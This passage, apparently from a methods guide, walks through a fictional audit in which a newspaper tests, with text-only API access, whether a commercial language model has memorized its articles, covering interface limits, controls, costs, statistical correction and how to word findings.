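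The metric is hard for an outside auditor to use because it needs token probabilities, and because the random prefixes should come from the model's own training data, for which public web text is only a rough substitute. The auditor also has to choose n. Measuring the false-positive rate for a given n requires scoring texts that the model has not memorized, so the auditor still needs control texts.

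## An audit of a closed model, worked through

In this example, a regional newspaper wants to know whether a commercial language model has memorized its articles, and it can only send the model text and read the replies. The newspaper, the model and the results are fictional, but the prices and interface restrictions are those of real models in late 2026.

### The question

The editors first want to know whether the developer trained on their archive. They can't determine this with text-only access, because most training text leaves no trace that an outsider can detect. They also want to know how often users see their articles, but only the developer's logs could show that. So they narrow the question to whether the model, given the opening of an article, reproduces what comes next more exactly than it does for comparable articles it cannot have trained on.

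The newspaper has a program draw 500 articles at random from its 60,000 staff-written news reports from 2015 to 2023. Because the draw is random, the developer cannot object that the editors picked unusually predictable articles, and the auditor can estimate a rate for the whole archive.

### What the interface allows

The auditor reads the provider's documentation before choosing a test, because newer models accept fewer settings than older ones did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without token probabilities or a choice of temperature, according to its *Changelog* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can lift the same restriction on the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna by turning off hidden reasoning, but they can't turn it off on Astra. An auditor might therefore get probabilities from a smaller model, but they would not show what Astra has memorized.

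Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists similar limits. Requests that use prefill return an error, and the guide tells customers to omit temperature and related settings. Hidden reasoning is always on and counts toward the length limit, so a request with a low limit can end before the model writes any text.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that a refusal arrives as a successful response with the label "refusal". A script that looks only for errors would therefore record it as a reply that did not match the article. Questions about biology or cybersecurity may also go to a different model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, this happens automatically in most Claude applications, but programmers have to configure it. If they do, an older model might answer a prompt taken from a report on a hospital outbreak.

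Google Cloud documents a filter aimed at memorized text. Its interface can stop a reply with the label RECITATION, meaning that the content "may be a recitation from a source". The label does not identify the source, so the auditor learns only that the filter found a resemblance to some text.

A model can also change during an audit while its name stays the same. OpenAI regularly updates the model behind the name "chat-latest", most recently on October 7. On September 25 it corrected an image-processing fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without renaming them, though that fix probably did not affect text.

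| Obstacle | Sign in the data | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| No token probabilities | An error message | Chooses a test that needs only text |
| No prefill | An error, or replies that discuss the article | Asks for a continuation in an ordinary message |
| Randomness that stays on | Different replies to the same prompt | Sends each prompt several times and keeps every reply |
| Hidden reasoning | Empty replies that stopped at the length limit | Raises the limit |
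| Refusals | Replies with a refusal label | Counts them separately for suspect and control texts |
| Recitation filter | Replies that break off with a filter label | Counts them separately and reads what came before the stop |
| Live web search | Exact matches with articles newer than the model | Leaves search off and checks the bill for search charges |
| A substitute model | A different model name in the response | Turns substitution off |
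| An update during the audit | Different results on the same fixed passages | Repeats those passages every day |

Of the obstacles here, only web search can lead to a false accusation, because a model that opens the newspaper's website can copy an article it never trained on. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists web search as a separate tool at $10 per 1,000 calls plus the cost of the tokens it retrieves, so an auditor who does not request the tool should see no such charge. The auditor may have less control over searches in a consumer chatbot, which is a good reason to use the programming interface.

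The newspaper's lawyer should read the provider's terms of use before testing begins, looking for clauses on automated queries, extraction of text and publication of test results. If the newspaper breaks the terms, the provider could close its account partway through the audit, leaving an incomplete data set and a dispute about how the auditor obtained it. Lau and colleagues report that they tested five commercial models within the standard terms, although their test did not try to make the models reproduce whole passages.

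### The choice of test

The auditor chooses the plain continuation test. It gives the model the first 150 words of an article, asks for the next 40 words as published, and compares the reply with the real text. Forty words are about 54 tokens, slightly more than the standard target.

This test misses most of what a model has memorized, but the alternatives fit this case worse. Searching the model's free output for newspaper text would almost never turn up these particular articles. The test by Lau and colleagues needs prefill and works poorly on single texts, and SimMIA would take thousands of calls per article. Tests that use multiple-choice questions or missing names are cheap to run, but they have done little better than guessing on single passages from ordinary texts. PEARL's results depend on which letters the auditor happens to damage. The newspaper planted no marks before publication,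 so it cannot test for them.

A long continuation is also easier to explain than a score, because an editor or a judge can read the model's reply next to the article.

The auditor scores each reply by the longest unbroken run of words it shares with the 40-word target, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Because replies vary, the auditor prompts the model five times per article and keeps the best score. Five tries will catch 97% of passages that the model produces half the time, but only 41% of those it produces one time in ten. Twenty tries would catch 88% of these rarer passages and cost four times as much.

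### The controls and the pilot

The auditor needs control articles that the model cannot have trained on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's knowledge cutoff as April 30, 2026, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for the Claude model. The invented model has a cutoff of April 30. The auditor skips May, in case the developer added some newer pages, and picks 1,000 articles from June to November that match the archive sample in subject and length. Before scoring, the auditor removes agency copy, long quotations and standard notices from both groups and checks that a simple classifier cannot tell them apart.

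The auditor also adds 20 passages from famous public-domain books, which the model has almost certainly memorized. If the model cannot continue these, its failure to continue the newspaper's articles is very weak evidence that it hasn't memorized them. Success on the book passages is less informative, because a filter may allow them and still block news articles.

The pilot uses the 20 famous passages, 20 archive articles outside the sample and 20 spare recent ones. In the first round, with a limit of 100 tokens per reply, 41 of the 60 replies are empty. The auditor raises the limit to 2,000 and nearly all the replies contain text, but in nine of them the model discusses the article instead of continuing it. A clearer instruction fixes that in the third round, and the model reproduces 18 of the 20 famous passages. When the model refuses, the auditor records the refusal and does not try to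 get around it.

Before sending any of the 500 sampled articles to the model, the auditor writes down the prompt, scoring rule, number of tries and statistical threshold, and leaves a dated copy with a third party.

### Calls and cost

The main run covers 500 archive articles, 1,000 controls and 20 famous passages, with five tries each, for a total of 7,600 calls. In the pilot, an average call used 300 tokens of input and 400 of output, including about 350 tokens of hidden reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for their flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. At that price the run costs:

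- input: 7,600 × 300 = 2.28 million tokens, or $18
- output: 7,600 × 400 = 3.04 million tokens, or $122

The total is about $140, and about three quarters of it pays for reasoning the auditor does not need. OpenAI takes 40% off eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours, which would reduce the total to $84.

The auditor sends the archive articles and controls in random order over three days, so that if the provider changes the model on the second day, the change affects both groups alike. To detect such a change, the auditor also sends the famous passages every morning, once each on the first two days and three times each on the last.

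### Testing 500 articles at once

| | Archive articles (500) | Controls (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Run of at least 11 words | 19 | 9 |
| Run of at least 17 words | 12 | 0 |
| All 40 words | 7 | 0 |
| Refusal on all five tries | 15 | 31 |

The longest run in any control is 16 words, most of them the full name of a state agency.

At a 1% false-positive rate, an article must have a longer run than the tenth-highest control, which means at least 11 words. Nineteen articles pass. But if the model had memorized none of the 500, a 1% rate would still produce five false positives on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. So the newspaper cannot publish the 19 titles as a list of memorized articles.

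The strictest correction divides 5% by the number of tests. With 500 tests, each article would need a p-value of at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 controls. At 20 staff reports a day, the newspaper would take 500 days to publish that many, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

The auditor chose the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. With 500 articles and a 5% limit on the expected share of false alarms, the r-th lowest p-value may be at most r × 0.0001. Twelve articles beat all 1,000 controls, so each has a p-value of 1/1,001, or just under 0.001. The limit for the twelfth is 0.0012, so all 12 pass. The other seven articles each tie with or fall below at least one control, so their p-values are at least 2/1,001, or just under 0.002. The limit is only 0.0019 even for the nineteenth article, so the auditor names none of these seven. If only nine articles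 had beaten every control, the limit would have been 0.0009 and the auditor could not have named any.

Testing a second passage from each of the 19 articles would also remove some false alarms. The two tests are not fully independent, though, because an article with a very predictable style could cause a false alarm both times.

The 12 articles are 2.4% of the sample. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.2% to 4.2%, or roughly 700 to 2,500 of the archive's 60,000 articles. This interval accounts only for sampling error, not for memorized text that did not appear in five tries or that refusals hid. The model refused about equally often for archive articles (3.0%) and controls (3.1%), so a refusal is not itself a sign of memorization. In the worst case, all 15 refused articles were memorized too, which would raise the share in the sample to 5.4%.

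### Wording the conclusion

The auditor searches the web for the 12 passages and finds five of them on other sites, so the developer may not have taken the text from the newspaper. The report concludes:

The auditor gave the model the first 150 words of each of 500 randomly chosen articles. For 12 of them, the model reproduced at least 17 consecutive words of the next 40. It did this for none of 1,000 comparable articles published after its training cutoff. This is strong evidence that the model has memorized text from nearly all of the 12, although one may be a false alarm. The test does not show where the developer obtained the text, or whether the other 488 articles were in the training data.

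The report also gives the number of tries and the length of the opening, because Lemley and Cooper expect courts to consider whether the text is straightforward to extract. Here the user had to supply 150 words of the article to get 40 back, which is evidence of memorization but not evidence that the model can serve as a free substitute for the newspaper.

### If nothing comes out

Suppose instead that six articles reach 11 words and none reaches 17. Six is about what chance would produce, so the auditor has no evidence of memorization. Because none of the 500 randomly chosen articles reached 17 words, the auditor can still say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of the archive's articles would produce a run that long under the same conditions.

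The newspaper cannot conclude that the developer left its archive out of the training data. OLMo 2 32B reproduced its own training passages at a rate of 0.74%. At that rate, 500 training articles would yield 3.7 copies on average, and the chance of finding none would be only 2.4%.

That calculation leaves out the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. If that training cut recitation about 21-fold, as in Nasr and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with a related model, the average would fall to 0.17 copies in 500 articles, with an 84% chance of finding none. Based on these rough figures, which come from other models and texts, finding no copies could be the most likely outcome even if the developer had trained on every article.

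The auditor can therefore report that the model did not recite these articles in five tries each, on those dates and with those settings. If the model had also failed to recite the 20 famous passages, even this limited finding would be weak evidence about the model, since something in the interface might have been blocking every recitation.

### Is text-only access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out. They cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. Their results depend on how they write their prompts, and a developer who knows the test cases can change the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying problem. Casper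 and colleagues want auditors to have the weights and "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

For memorization, the argument applies mainly to null results. The 488 newspaper articles that the model did not reproduce may have been absent from the training data, present but not memorized, memorized but suppressed by later training, or blocked by a filter. Text-only access can't separate these explanations. A search of the corpus would show which articles were absent, and running the model without its filter would help distinguish the other explanations. Even then, Casper and colleagues' point about prompts would apply, because a different opening might bring out text that this one did not.

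A developer could answer much of the newspaper's question without releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces through which auditors run their own analyses on a model they cannot copy. An interface that returns the probability of a supplied text would be enough for this audit. Scoring all 1,500 articles once would take under 400,000 tokens, or about $3 at the flagship input price, and would detect much weaker memorization than five random tries can. But outside access has been shrinking. Casper and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning, or further training, to find what a model has stored but does not normally output, and OpenAI has now closed its fine-tuning service to new users.

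*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nevertheless argues for outside tests. It treats text-only access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the results are concrete evidence about the particular system people use. The auditor can test that system before harm occurs, without understanding how it works inside, and can easily repeat the queries.

The two positions are compatible. A 40-word copy of a news report is good evidence of memorization even if the auditor has not seen the weights, and the newspaper can collect it without the developer's permission. Anyone who wants assurance that the model has not memorized the archive needs the deeper access that Casper and colleagues describe. Given the warning about known test cases, the newspaper should also keep some of its sampled articles out of the published report, so that it can later check whether the developer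 reduced memorization in general or only blocked the published ones.

### What the report must state

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. For a memorization audit of this kind, others need:

- the question, the exact model name, the interface and the dates of the calls
- every setting, including the length limit, reasoning level, web search and substitute models
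- how the auditor chose the suspect articles and the controls, what the auditor removed and why, and the training cutoff the audit relied on
- the full prompt, the number of tries and the rule for a match
- the false-positive rate, the number of texts tested and the correction for testing many at once
- the results for suspect texts and controls side by side, with refusals, empty replies and filter stops counted separately
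- the number of calls, the cost, and every other test or prompt the auditor tried, including the ones that found nothing
- the date on which the auditor fixed the rules, and who holds the raw replies and any articles kept back
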